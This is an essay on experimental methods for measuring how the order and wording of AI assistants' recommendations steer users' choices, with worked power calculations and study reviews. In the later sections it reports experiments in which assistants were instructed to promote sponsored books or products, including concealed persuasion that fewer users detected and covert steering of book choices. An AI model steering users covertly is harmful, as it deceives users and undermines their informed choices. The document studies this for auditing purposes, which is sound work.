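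Higher stakes may encourage people to look further, but none of these experiments varied the stakes while keeping the list the same. In the random Expedia lists, position still influenced which hotels people booked with their own money, so high stakes don't remove the effect. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the mock booking results, because the effect of position was not significantly different for participants who finished quickly.

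## Running the experiment on an assistant that shows a list or carousel

An answer that puts each option on its own card is the easiest kind to test, because an experimenter can move a card without rewriting any text. ChatGPT's product carousel works this way. Apps that run inside ChatGPT can show carousels too, and OpenAI's *UI guidelines* advise developers to put three to eight items in each.

The simplest version of the experiment swaps the first two cards in a random half of answers. It measures how much more often users choose the assistant's original first option when it comes first than when it comes second.

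### The protocol

Before collecting any data, the experimenter publishes a plan, called a pre-registration, that fixes the main outcome, the rules for excluding answers and the number of answers. The outcome might be whether the user books the hotel that was originally listed first within seven days, counting anyone who books nothing as a "no". Without a fixed outcome, an experimenter can find an effect by luck by choosing among several. If order had no effect on any of five independent outcomes, there would still be a 23% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level.

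Each answer then goes through these steps:

1. Decide whether the answer is eligible. It might qualify if it has at least two hotel cards that aren't ads.
2. Let the assistant finish. If the experimenter asked for a second answer with hotel B first, the assistant might also describe the hotels differently, and the comparison would mix order with wording.
3. Extract each card whole, including its picture, price, description, link and any label. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT itself generates labels such as "Most popular", so a label left behind in first place would transfer that praise to a different product. A number such as "1." belongs to the position, so it stays where it is.
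4. Check the text for anything the swap would spoil. "The first option" would now point to the wrong hotel, and so would "cheaper than the one above". "My top pick is hotel A" would still be true, but it would tell users which hotel the assistant preferred under either order. Leave such answers out before flipping the coin. An experimenter who dropped only the swapped answers that read oddly would end up comparing different kinds of request.
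5. Flip the coin and save the result under the user and the answer. She then sees the same order if she reloads the page, as Powermeter's volunteers did.
6. Show the cards after the same wait in both groups. Assistants usually display an answer as they write it, so users may notice if it appears all at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, recommend running the same process for everyone and discarding its output for the control group. When they reranked feeds on X, the first load took about three seconds longer, and only 24 of 1,256 participants mentioned it.
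7. Log every answer shown, including those that lead to no click. Record the original order, the order shown, the cards that fitted on the screen without swiping, the device and the user's choice.
8. Compare the groups as the coin assigned them, even if some swaps failed to display. Dropping the failures would again leave different requests in the two groups.

The swap can also cause errors later in the conversation, because the assistant's record still has hotel A first. If a user who saw B first types "book the second one", she means A, but the assistant may book B. A company can prevent this by writing the displayed order into the conversation's history. An outside experimenter may not be able to do that, but could ask everyone in the study to refer to hotels by name.

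### Hiding the order from the model

The developer of an app inside ChatGPT may be able to randomize the order of the cards while keeping that order out of the model's input. A hotel-booking app, for example, sends its results to ChatGPT from its own server. According to OpenAI's *Build an MCP server*, these results can include structured content for the model and a separate field that is hidden from it. The app could list the hotels alphabetically in the structured content and put the random order in the hidden field, where only the carousel would use it. OpenAI also lets an app save the state of its display, which would keep the order the same when the user returns.

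However, ChatGPT shows an app's carousel before the model writes the accompanying text, so the experimenter can't check that text before showing the cards. The model might write "the first hotel" and mean the first in the alphabet. If the experimenter can read the conversations afterwards, she can still safely drop such answers, as long as she judges the text without looking at the order shown. The model didn't know the result of the coin flip, so it will have written such text about equally often in both groups.

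It is unclear how many answers this would remove. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the follow-up text should be short and shouldn't repeat the cards, but a developer complains in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Control message after app tool call* that the text is often "anything but short" and that the setting for limiting it seems weak.

### Answer, conversation or user

The experimenter can randomize the order per answer, per conversation or per user. Randomizing per answer gives the most precise estimate from a given number of users, because a traveller who always books the cheapest hotel will usually see both orders, so her habits affect both groups alike. But the order in one answer may influence what she does after the next, and a list that changes order when the assistant repeats it could look like a mistake.

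Flipping the coin once per conversation avoids that inconsistency and also suits choices that take several turns. Someone planning a trip might ask for hotels, then for quieter ones, then for ones near a station, and book only once. If each answer had its own coin flip, the experimenter couldn't tell which of the three orders to attribute the booking to.

Flipping the coin once per user shows what happens as people get used to an ordering. If the assistant's second choice always came first, users might learn to read further down. The other designs can't measure this because they keep mixing the two orders. But flipping once per user requires more users, and half of them get the assistant's second choice on top for the whole study.

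### How many answers the experiment needs

Let p₁ be the share of users who choose the original first option when it comes first, and p₂ the share when it comes second. Experimenters usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, called 80% power, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of answers needed in each group is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

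The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a fall from 43% to 24%, the size of the effect on Google's top result, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.245 + 0.182) / 0.19² ≈ 93

Halving the difference an experiment needs to detect roughly quadruples the number of answers it needs. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, aimed for 400 people per group, enough to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points. In their carousel, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book when those books came first, against the 20% expected by chance. An experiment that had to measure both rates would need about 600 people per group to detect that difference.

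These figures assume that every answer comes from a different user. Ten answers from one person carry less information than ten from different people, because her choices resemble one another. If each user stays in one group and contributes m answers, the experimenter has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same user. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always lead to the same outcome. With ten answers per user and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9:

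| Difference to detect | Answers per group, one per user | Answers per group, ten per user | Users per group in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% against 24% | about 93 | about 180 | 18 |
| 26.8% against 20% | about 600 | about 1,150 | 115 |
| 52% against 48% | about 2,450 | about 4,650 | 466 |

Collecting more answers from the same users soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.1, 500 answers from one user give about as much information as ten from different users. The 18 users in the top row would also be too few in practice, since one or two unusual users could change the result.

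Flipping the coin for each answer removes most of this inflation but not all, because some users follow the order more than others. Suppose the position effect averages 4 points but has a standard deviation of 20 points between users. With 30 users, the margin of error on the average is at least 7 points, no matter how many answers each user gets.

The choice of outcome also changes how many answers the experiment needs. Google's 43% and 24% leave out searches without a click. If a third of answers led to no click and the experimenter counted them too, each group would need about 166 answers instead of 93. Bookings are rarer than clicks, and detecting a fall in a hotel's booking rate from 2% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 answers per group.

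### A small human baseline

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares AI shopping agents with 30 people, who each made 50 choices between two similar products, such as two pairs of headphones. In many of the choices, one product had an added line such as "This product is a best seller!" Participants were 4 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it came first, but the difference was not statistically significant.

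The study was too small to reliably detect an effect of that size. A 4-point effect means 52% choose the first product and 48% the second. Even if all 1,500 choices had come from different people, the chance of detecting this would have been only about 34%, and the margin of error would have been about 5 points. The result is consistent with an effect of zero or of 9 points. In addition, no assistant recommended the products, so participants had no reason to treat first place as advice. Cherep and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found larger effects, including an advantage of around 30% for the first of two items, and others in which later items did better.

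Using AI agents in place of people can save money and help to test the software, but their results aren't a reliable guide to how order will affect people. When Cherep and colleagues gave the same pairs to 17 models, the effect of viewing a product first ranged from 89 points in its favour for GPT-4.1 Nano to 35 points against it for Claude 3.5 Haiku. An experimenter also can't assume that people respond less to order than models do. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) tentatively infers that, in lists ordered by popularity, position mattered much more to people than to AI agents.

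### Experiments by the company

The company that runs an assistant is best placed to run this experiment. It can randomize the cards on phones as well as computers, it knows the original order, and it has plenty of users. It also has a stake in the result, so outsiders would need access to the plan and the logs to check what it reports.

Companies already run large randomized tests on assistants, but usually to find the better ranker. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (Ntimane, Cunha and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Concierge, an assistant that recommends homes and schedules visits for the Latin American housing marketplace QuintoAndar. Between April 7 and May 8, 2026, a random half of users got recommendations in the existing order. For the other half, a language model scored each candidate home against the user's request, and the assistant reordered the homes by score.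 Over more than 200,000 recommendations, the new ranker raised the click rate by 5.3% and scheduled visits by 4.8%, both in relative terms.

These increases are good evidence that the new ranker worked better, but they don't measure the effect of position. Concierge shows only the top five homes, so reranking can change which homes appear as well as their order. In one of the paper's examples, giving the model a flat's written description moved that flat from 15th place to first.

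Suppose the old ranker got 38 clicks per 100 answers and the new one got 40, about 5.3% more. If users compare all five homes and ignore the order, the extra clicks could come from replacing a worse home with a better one. If the five homes stayed the same, the extra clicks could come from moving the best one to the top, where more people saw it. The test can't distinguish these explanations. It could also miss a strong position effect. If both rankers put equally attractive homes first, the click rates might be the same even if half of users always took the first home.

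Answers also took 4.2 seconds longer on average in the group with the new ranker. If the wait discouraged some users, the new recommendations themselves had a larger benefit than the measured 5.3%.

Four groups would separate the effect of which homes are shown from the effect of their order. Two groups would get the old ranker's five homes, one group in that ranker's order and the other in random order. The other two would get the new ranker's five homes, one group in the new ranker's order and the other in random order. Comparing the two randomly ordered groups would show the value of choosing better homes. Comparing each ranker's two groups would show how much its order steers users' choices. All four groups would need the same delay.

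QuintoAndar would need only the swap to measure a position effect by itself. Detecting a 4-point effect with ten answers per user takes about 9,300 answers, less than 5% of what the company logged that month.

### Experiments by outside auditors

An auditor can rearrange the cards with a browser extension, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did with search results. This tests the real assistant on people's real questions without needing the company's agreement. Outside experiments can be fairly large. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) cites one by Agarwal and Sen that followed 1,000 users for two weeks to measure the effect of Google's AI summaries on clicks.

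The main difficulty is collecting enough eligible answers. People search the web many times a day but ask an assistant for a hotel or a laptop much less often. Suppose each participant asks for recommendations five times a month and half of the answers pass the text check. Collecting 600 answers in each group within a month would take 480 participants. Detecting a 4-point effect in the same time would take 1,960.

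Extensions also work mainly on computers. Piccardi and colleagues note that modifying a company's phone app may break its terms of service, and that security features often prevent it. Participants who also use the assistant on a phone will see some answers that the experiment does not change. In the study of *GPTFootprint* (2025), an extension that shows the environmental impact of chatbot use, the researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT only in Chrome for seven days. This restriction keeps the data complete, but it changes how people normally use the assistant and leaves out anyone who mostly uses a phone.

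An extension can stop working whenever the company redesigns its page, so auditors need to monitor it throughout the study. The extension can rearrange only the cards the assistant has sent, so an auditor can measure how moving a hotel from second place to first affects bookings, but can't see the hotels the assistant considered and left out.

### Experiments in a researcher's own interface

Researchers who build their own assistant can control everything users see. Salvi and colleagues built a shopping chat with a swipeable carousel, a catalogue of 5,495 e-books and five language models. They recruited regular e-book readers online and told them they would receive the book they chose. Because of logistical problems, the researchers later paid them the price of the book instead, but participants did not know this while choosing. At the $2 the researchers paid each person, a study with 1,200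 participants would cost $2,400, plus bonuses and recruitment fees.

With this design, researchers can record every final choice, including those of people who never click for more details, and can fix the wording in advance so that no answer fails the text check. But choosing a free e-book is a small decision, and Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that their setting lacks the costs of a real purchase, covers only one product and lasts a single session. Participants may also trust an unfamiliar assistant less than one they have used for years, or give it more attention because they know they are in a study.

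Researchers can restore some realism by letting participants check other sources. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants used a chatbot inside a survey but could also search the web or consult other chatbots. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited. A similar design could show whether people who check other sites before choosing a hotel are less likely to pick the ones the assistant listed first.

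### Consent and harm

Outside researchers need approval from an ethics board and participants' informed consent. Piccardi and colleagues advise telling people what an extension does and doesn't collect, and making sure it stops collecting data when the study ends. Conversations with an assistant can be more revealing than search queries. Powermeter stored the positions of clicks but not the queries. An assistant study could similarly check the text on the participant's computer and send back only the card positions and the choice. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants could see which web addresses the extension had recorded and delete any they didn't want to share.

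Telling participants beforehand that the first two hotels may have swapped places could change the result, because they would have less reason to trust the order. One compromise is to say beforehand that the study may change how recommendations appear, and to explain the swap afterwards. Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, then told them which books the assistant had promoted and let them reconsider. In the group where the chat had only placed sponsored books first, the share who kept their book instead of taking $1 fell by 3.2 points. A hotel study could also let people reconsider by explaining the swap while they can still cancel for free.

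Experimenters can estimate the harm in advance. Suppose the assistant's second hotel is worth €10 less to a typical user than its first, and swapping them causes 19 in every 100 users to choose the worse hotel instead of the better one. With 93 swapped answers, the total loss is 93 × 0.19 × €10, or about €177. A full shuffle of eight cards could cause a larger loss, because it sometimes puts the worst option first. For medical or urgent requests, even one bad choice may be unacceptable, so the eligibility rules should exclude those requests.

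Swapping only hotels with similar prices and ratings would reduce the harm further. But users may follow the order more when the options are similar, so the result would apply only to such choices.

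## When order cannot be changed without changing the words

An assistant that answers in prose usually ties its recommendations together. Suppose it writes:

> For a quiet stay, I'd pick Hotel Avenida. It's on a side street in Estrela and costs €120 a night. Casa do Rio is €15 cheaper, but it's on a busier road, so I'd ask for a room at the back.

An experimenter who wants Casa do Rio first could swap the first and last sentences. Casa do Rio would then be "€15 cheaper" than a hotel not yet mentioned, and "It's on a side street" would describe the wrong hotel. Moving both Avenida sentences to the end fixes the pronoun but puts the endorsement late, where it reads like a conclusion. Swapping only the names would be worse, because the answer would then falsely place Casa do Rio on the quiet street.

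A language model could rewrite the answer so that it reads naturally:

> Casa do Rio costs €105 a night, but it's on a busy road, so I'd ask for a room at the back. Hotel Avenida is €15 more and is on a side street in Estrela. For a quiet stay, I'd pick that one.

The facts are the same, but the €15 is now described as an extra cost of the Avenida instead of a saving at Casa do Rio. If bookings of Casa do Rio rise by 12 percentage points, either the order or the new wording may have caused the rise. Swapping whole product cards avoids this problem only because each card makes sense by itself.

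### What "A first" has to mean

The definition of the position effect assumes that "A first" is a single treatment. If the assistant writes a new text each time, "A first" covers thousands of different answers, some of which praise A more warmly than others. This violates the assumption of "no hidden values of treatment", which *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) includes in the standard assumptions behind a randomized experiment.

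Let Y(o, w) be 1 if a user books A after seeing order o in wording w, and 0 if she doesn't. Let w_AB and w_BA be the wordings the model writes for the two orders. An experiment that lets the model rewrite its answer measures

E[Y(AB, w_AB)] − E[Y(BA, w_BA)]

= {E[Y(AB, w_AB)] − E[Y(BA, w_AB)]} + {E[Y(BA, w_AB)] − E[Y(BA, w_BA)]}

The first curly bracket is the effect of order with the wording held fixed, and the second is the effect of wording with the order held fixed. The experiment measures only their sum. Both brackets contain E[Y(BA, w_AB)], the booking rate for an answer that lists B first but keeps the wording written for listing A first. For the hotel paragraph, such an answer wouldn't make sense, because "€15 cheaper" has to follow a mention of another hotel. The effect of order alone therefore has no clear meaning for that paragraph, so more data can't help isolate it.

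The sum still measures the total effect of an instruction about order. A company that wants to favour hotel A might tell its model to list A first. Randomizing that instruction measures its effect on bookings through order and wording together. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, recommend defining a treatment broadly enough to include whatever must change along with it. For example, changing a passage's political orientation also changes its rhetoric, so the rhetoric belongs to the treatment. By the same reasoning, the experimenter can report the effect of the instruction but shouldn't call it a position effect.

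### Fixed blocks of text

To isolate the effect of order, an experimenter can write a block of text for each hotel that makes sense anywhere in the answer, with no comparisons or endorsements. A program then joins the blocks in either order. The resulting answer is less realistic, because ordinary prose often compares the options. Reading that Casa do Rio is €15 cheaper gives someone a reason to weigh the two hotels against each other. Without such comparisons, readers may just take the first hotel, so the position effect could differ from the one in ordinary prose.

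Fixed blocks work best when the texts are naturally separate, like the AI summary and the customer reviews on an Amazon product page. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, randomly assigned 278 people to see either the summary or the reviews first, without changing a word of either. Each person rated a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags on five-point scales after reading the seller's description, again after the first source, and again after the second. The researchers also varied whether the summary and the reviews were positive or negative, so the two sometimes conflicted.

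Their statistical model implies that a summary moved people's attitudes 0.89 points in its own direction when it came before the reviews, but only 0.39 points when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either place. Most of the summary's influence came from negative summaries, which moved attitudes by about 1.5 points when they came first, compared with 0.3 for positive ones. The sellers' descriptions may already have given people a good opinion of the products, leaving positive summaries little room to raise it.

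This is good evidence that moving an unchanged piece of AI text can change how people respond to it. It is weaker evidence about their final opinions, because Wang, Goyal and colleagues measured the change in rating immediately after each source. Someone who lowers her rating after a negative summary and raises it again after good reviews counts as influenced, even if her final rating is what it would have been anyway. Comparing final ratings under the two orders would measure steering more directly. The purchases were also hypothetical, and the researchers made the negative summaries by reversing the judgments in Amazon's real summaries, which tend to be more restrained.

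### Several rewrites of each answer

If the answer has to read like normal prose, the experimenter can write many versions for each order and show each user one at random. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, recommend using many texts for each condition. To study American support for protesters in Hong Kong, they built short texts from two or three arguments, each with many wordings, which gave more than 500,000 combinations. In two surveys of about 2,000 people each, texts that mentioned an earlier US legal commitment to Hong Kong substantially increased support.

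Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles from two leading political science journals that used text as a treatment. Of the 29 survey experiments among them, 97% used a single text for each condition. In 66%, some other feature of the text could have explained the result, a problem they call *aliasing*. In a hotel experiment, aliasing would occur if every answer that listed hotel A first also described it at greater length.

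Averaging over many rewrites of each order reduces the random error from wording, but it does not remove a bias that all the rewrites share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hotel A's booking rate varies between rewrites of the same order with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With one text for each order, the comparison has a random error of about 7 points from wording alone, however many users take part. With 25 texts for each order, that error falls to about 1.4 points. But if the model praises whichever hotel it lists first, that praise appears in all 25 texts and still biases the comparison.

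Asking a model to change only the order doesn't reliably remove that bias. *RATE* (2024), a method for testing reward models (models that score AI answers), uses rewrites to change one attribute of a text, such as its sentiment. The rewrites can also unintentionally change grammar, tone or other features. As a partial remedy, the method rewrites the text a second time to reverse the first change. If the twice-rewritten text scores differently from the original, the rewriting itself has affected the score.

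An experimenter could use the same method on hotel answers. She would have the model move B to the top, then have it move A back, and compare the two rewrites. Both would share the habits that the model shows in every rewrite, such as using long sentences, so those habits wouldn't bias the comparison. A habit of praising whichever hotel is at the top still would, because it favours A in one text and B in the other.

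### Randomizing order and endorsement separately

A factorial design varies two things independently. The experimenter uses fixed blocks for hotels A and B and adds a last line that endorses one of them, such as "My pick is Hotel A." One coin decides the order of the blocks and another decides which hotel the last line names. The line always comes at the end, so its own position never changes. These invented numbers show A's share of bookings in the four groups:

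| Invented shares of bookings for A | Last line endorses A | Last line endorses B |
|---|---|---|
| A listed first | 72% | 50% |
| B listed first | 64% | 34% |

When the last line endorses A, moving A to the top raises its share by 8 points (72 − 64). When the line endorses B, the same move raises A's share by 16 points (50 − 34), so the average position effect is 12 points. Endorsing A instead of B raises A's share by 22 points when A is first and 30 points when it is second, an average of 26 points.

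Suppose the experimenter had let the model rewrite its answer, and the model always endorsed the hotel it listed first. She would have seen only the 72% and 34% groups and reported a position effect of 38 points. That is the sum of the average effects of order (12 points) and endorsement (26 points), and more than three times the effect of order alone.

The example also contains an *interaction*, because the position effect depends on the endorsement. A single average doesn't show this, and the right average depends on how often the assistant endorses each hotel in practice. Egami and colleagues describe a general measure, the average marginal component effect, which averages one feature's effect over the other features using weights the researcher chooses. If the assistant endorses A in 80% of its answers, the average position effect is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 16 = 9.6 points.

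Measuring both average effects takes no more users than measuring one, because every user contributes to both comparisons. Detecting an interaction takes many more users. With the usual 80% power, detecting the 12-point position effect would take about 500 users in total, while the 8-point difference between the two position effects would take about 4,450. Each extra yes-or-no feature also doubles the number of groups, so varying order, endorsement, length and a caveat about the rival hotel would take 16 groups.

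Some combinations may also look strange to users. An assistant can list one hotel first and endorse another, but if it rarely does so, users may notice the mismatch and think harder than they normally would.

### Estimating the effect of wording from existing answers

Auditors often can't write an assistant's answers, so they must work with the texts it produces. Political scientists face the same problem with speeches and advertisements, and have developed methods for estimating the effect of one feature of a text.

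Egami and colleagues use a codebook function, a rule that reduces each text to a few recorded features. For hotel answers, these might be whether A comes first and whether the assistant endorses it. The researcher then compares users who saw texts with different codes. This requires *sufficiency*, meaning that two texts with the same codes would get the same response on average. In their example, two candidate biographies both mention military service, but one adds that the candidate was dishonourably discharged. A codebook that records only military service gives both the same code. A hotel codebook could similarly give the same code to "I'd pick A" and "I'd pick A if you can stand the noise".

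Researchers can also mislead themselves while writing the codebook. If they read 2,000 conversations, notice that users often booked hotels described as "charming", and then test the effect of "charming" on the same conversations, they may only be confirming a coincidence. Egami and colleagues recommend developing the codebook on one part of the data, typically half, and then using the other part once, to estimate the effect.

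Aliasing also remains a problem when researchers randomly assign whole texts to readers, because randomization makes the groups of readers comparable but not the texts themselves. Fong and Grimmer show that researchers must also assume that the features they didn't record either have no effect on the outcome or are unrelated to the feature under study. Studies without any randomization have to make the same assumption about omitted variables.

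Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, use a language model to adjust for features that nobody recorded. The method works as follows:

1. An open model, such as Meta's Llama 3, generates the texts or repeats existing ones word for word.
2. The researcher saves the model's internal representation of each text, a long list of numbers from which the model produces the words.
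3. A neural network learns to predict readers' responses from those numbers. In doing so, it compresses them into a short summary, called a deconfounder, of everything in the text that affects the response apart from the feature under study.
4. The researcher compares texts that have the feature with texts that lack it but have similar summaries.

Because an open model can repeat existing texts, an auditor could in principle apply the method to answers from a closed assistant such as ChatGPT. Imai and Nakamura warn that generating texts with a language model doesn't by itself remove confounding. A model that has learned from real texts which ideas go together may change several when the prompt mentions only one.

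The method also requires *separability*, meaning that the feature can be changed without changing the other features that matter. Researchers can look for violations by estimating each text's chance of having the feature, given its summary. Chances very close to 0% or 100% suggest a violation. If an assistant always endorses the hotel it lists first, the chance is 100% for every hotel in first place, and no comparison is possible. Search logs have the same problem when results never change position.

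Nakamura and Imai extended the method to treat a text as a sequence of sentences. They reanalysed the Hong Kong experiment and found that the effect of mentioning the US commitment depended on where in the text it appeared. An endorsement might therefore have a different effect at the start of an assistant's answer than at the end, even if the hotels stay in the same order.

These methods are useful when an auditor has only records. A factorial design is better when an experimenter controls the text, because random assignment guarantees the independence that the other methods have to assume.

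### Placement and persuasion in a book-shopping experiment

The best evidence on how order and wording compare comes from e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues. In two studies in January and February 2026, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose a book from a large catalogue. Some used ordinary search, and the rest talked to a shopping assistant running on one of five models, chosen at random: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2.

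Each time the assistant searched the catalogue, it received the five books that best matched its query, and the software labelled one of them "sponsored" at random. If sponsorship had no influence, 20% of readers would choose a sponsored book, whatever their preferences. For example, if everyone preferred the most famous of the five books, that book would be the sponsored one in a fifth of cases. The researchers therefore didn't need a separate group to measure this baseline.

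The five groups differed in how the software or the assistant promoted the sponsored books:

| Group | Treatment of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | Top two of ten results on each page | 22.4% | 18.3–26.5% |
| Chat, placement | First in the carousel, neutral description | 26.8% | 22.5–31.2% |
| Chat, persuasion | First in the carousel, and the model promotes them | 61.2% | 56.4–65.9% |
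| Chat, persuasion with disclosure | As above, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 50.6–60.4% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | The model promotes them but hides its intent | 40.7% | 35.9–45.5% |

The chat placement group comes close to testing order alone, because the assistant described sponsored and other books in almost identical language on all seven of the researchers' measures, including length and emotional tone. Placing a random book first had a steering effect of 6.8 points compared with a random order. The first book received 26.8% of choices, about 8.5 points more than the average of 18.3% for each of the other four places.

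In the persuasion group, the sponsored books were still first, but the model was also instructed to persuade readers to choose them. This instruction raised the share by another 34.4 points, but it changed many things at once. Descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of the other books, and the model praised the sponsored books more and warned readers about the other books.

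The experiment wasn't a full factorial design, because no group saw a promoted book in a random position. If the effects of order and persuasion add up, the share in that missing group would be about 54.4%, which is 61.2% minus the 6.8 points for placement. It could be lower if persuasion works best on the book at the top, or higher if readers seek out a promoted book wherever it is.

Search placement had no clear effect, since the difference between 22.4% and 20% could be due to chance. The 4.4-point gap between search and chat placement isn't statistically significant either. Its interval runs from −3.9 to 12.7 points, so the data can't show whether moving a book to the top matters more in a chat than on a search page. The search and chat conditions also differed in more than the interface, because each search page showed ten books with two sponsored ones on top.

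Disclosure lowered the share by 5.7 points, but this change was also not significant. The true effect could be anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the result does not show that labels make no difference. More than half of readers chose a sponsored book despite a warning and a label. The researchers ran the disclosure and concealment groups two weeks after the first study ended, so differences between the two sets of volunteers could also have affected these comparisons.

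Telling the model to hide its intent made it 20.5 points less persuasive, but also made the promotion harder to spot. In the concealed group, 14.6% of readers said they had noticed any bias, compared with 22.3% in the ordinary persuasion group. Most of those who noticed could name a sponsored book. Asking users whether an assistant steered them would therefore miss most of the steering in this experiment.

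The results were similar for all five models, with no significant differences between them. But each model had only about 80 readers in each group, too few to rule out fairly large differences.

Readers didn't clearly value the sponsored books less. When Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 instead of their book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had really convinced readers. But readers may instead have lost little by choosing a sponsored book, because all five books matched their request about equally well. After learning which books the assistant had promoted, a net 5% or so of readers in each persuasion group gave up a book they had kept.

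### Which words were linked to persuasion

Salvi and colleagues also examined what the models wrote. They defined six ways of promoting a book, such as tying it to the reader's stated tastes, and five ways of disparaging one. Three language models checked every book description for these strategies, and the researchers counted a strategy as present only if all three detected it.

In the ordinary persuasion group, superlatives and emotional praise were 96 points more common for sponsored books than for the others. But they didn't predict which readers chose a sponsored book, probably because nearly every conversation contained them. The strongest predictor was hedging, or adding caveats or warnings about the other books. If a model hedged about every other book and never about the sponsored one, the reader was 20.9 points more likely to choose the sponsored book than if it treated them alike.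 Flat, minimal descriptions of the other books came next, at 18.9 points, followed by personalization at 11.8.

The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the 20.5-point gap between open and concealed persuasion these strategies could account for. This method compares the gap before and after adjusting for the strategies. Adjusting for them reduced the gap to 8.8 points. Also adjusting for measures of language, such as the length of each description, reduced it to 1.7 points.

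Salvi and colleagues say that these figures are associations. They randomized the instruction to persuade, but not whether each model hedged or personalized. If a reader says she can't decide between two books, the model may warn her about one of them, and an undecided reader may also be easy to persuade. Hedging would then predict her choice even if it had no effect. A factorial experiment could settle the question by randomly telling the model to hedge or not, and separately to personalize or not.

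If the associations are causal, the words about the other options matter as much as the words about the favoured one. An assistant could steer users toward the top hotel by criticising the others, and an auditor who read only the top hotel's description could miss it.

### Other experiments on steering by assistants

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) gave people a choice between two novels by Haruki Murakami, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. Participants in the United Kingdom first spent up to ten minutes talking to an assistant based on GPT-4. The assistant had instructions to favour *Norwegian Wood* for a random half of the participants and *Kafka on the Shore* for the other half. The analysis covers 528 people.

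Reversing the instruction changed the share of participants who chose a given book by about 36 percentage points. The researchers describe this as 36% of people switching their choice, but it is a net figure, like a position effect. If some people reacted against the assistant's advice, more than 36% of choices depended on the instruction. The assistant also influenced the roughly 61% of participants who noticed the steering.

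Order can't explain this result, because the researchers randomized the order of the two books separately. The assistant mentioned the favoured book much more often, though. *Norwegian Wood* came up about 15 times in an average conversation when the assistant favoured it and about 9 times when it didn't. A book mentioned that often has no single position in the conversation, so a test that moved only the first mention would change very little of what the user reads.

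The study had no neutral assistant. The researchers argue, plausibly, that one would have produced a result between the other two. But that result could have fallen anywhere between them, so the study doesn't show how far either instruction moved people from what they would have chosen with neutral advice. The purchase was also hypothetical, and participants knew the assistant was acting for a seller who preferred to sell certain books.

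*The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025) suggests that the products and the language, rather than greater trust, explain why shoppers spent more with an assistant in the Amazon clothing experiment. Among the 265 participants, those with an assistant reported less trust than those using ordinary search, and found the task harder. The assistants showed established brands, while Amazon's search tends to show best sellers. The assistant instructed to push expensive products also used slightly more positive and emotional language. In one conversation about a black T-shirt, it asked, "why not invest just a bit more" in better quality.

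A follow-up could isolate the effect of the language by keeping the list of T-shirts the same and randomizing only the sales talk. Zac and Gal also report that a neutral language model could detect manipulative wording in the conversations with moderate accuracy. Such a model could help auditors record the wording of many answers, although it would miss some of the steering.

### What a test of order alone would miss

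Suppose an auditor tests the persuasive book assistant by moving the sponsored book out of first place in a random half of answers, without changing the text. Readers in both halves would see long praise for the sponsored book and warnings about the others. If the praise works equally well in any position, the auditor would find a position effect of roughly 8 points, even though 61.2% of readers chose sponsored books from this assistant, 41 points above the baseline. If readers looked for the promoted book wherever it was, the position effect could be close to zero, and the auditor might clear an assistant that was steering two in five of its users.

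To catch this, the auditor has to change the wording as well as the order, and needs a reference for both. A coin flip gives a natural reference for order, but wording has no equivalent, because every description emphasizes some things and leaves out others. Salvi and colleagues used the catalogue's own descriptions in their placement group. Some books surely had better descriptions than others, but this didn't bias the comparison, because the sponsored books were chosen at random. A real assistant doesn't choose its favourites at random. If it favours hotels that already write attractive descriptions of themselves, an auditor who uses those descriptions as the neutral reference will underestimate how much the assistant's wording helps them. The auditor therefore needs to state the reference text when reporting an effect of wording, as well as the reference order when reporting a steering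 effect.

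## When the list changes between answers and over the conversation

In a search experiment, researchers rearrange a fixed set of results, but an assistant writes a new answer to every request. Two travellers who ask for a quiet hotel in Lisbon may therefore get different hotels as well as a different order. Hotel A might be first in one answer, third in another, and missing from the next.

### How much the lists vary

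Rand Fishkin of SparkToro, an audience research company, and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, tested how often AI tools repeat their lists of recommendations. Hundreds of volunteers ran 12 prompts a total of 2,961 times in ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search, asking for recommendations for things like headphones, chef's knives and cancer hospitals. The chance of getting the same list twice was less than 1 in 100, and the chance of getting the same list in the same order was about 1 in 1,000, according to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*.

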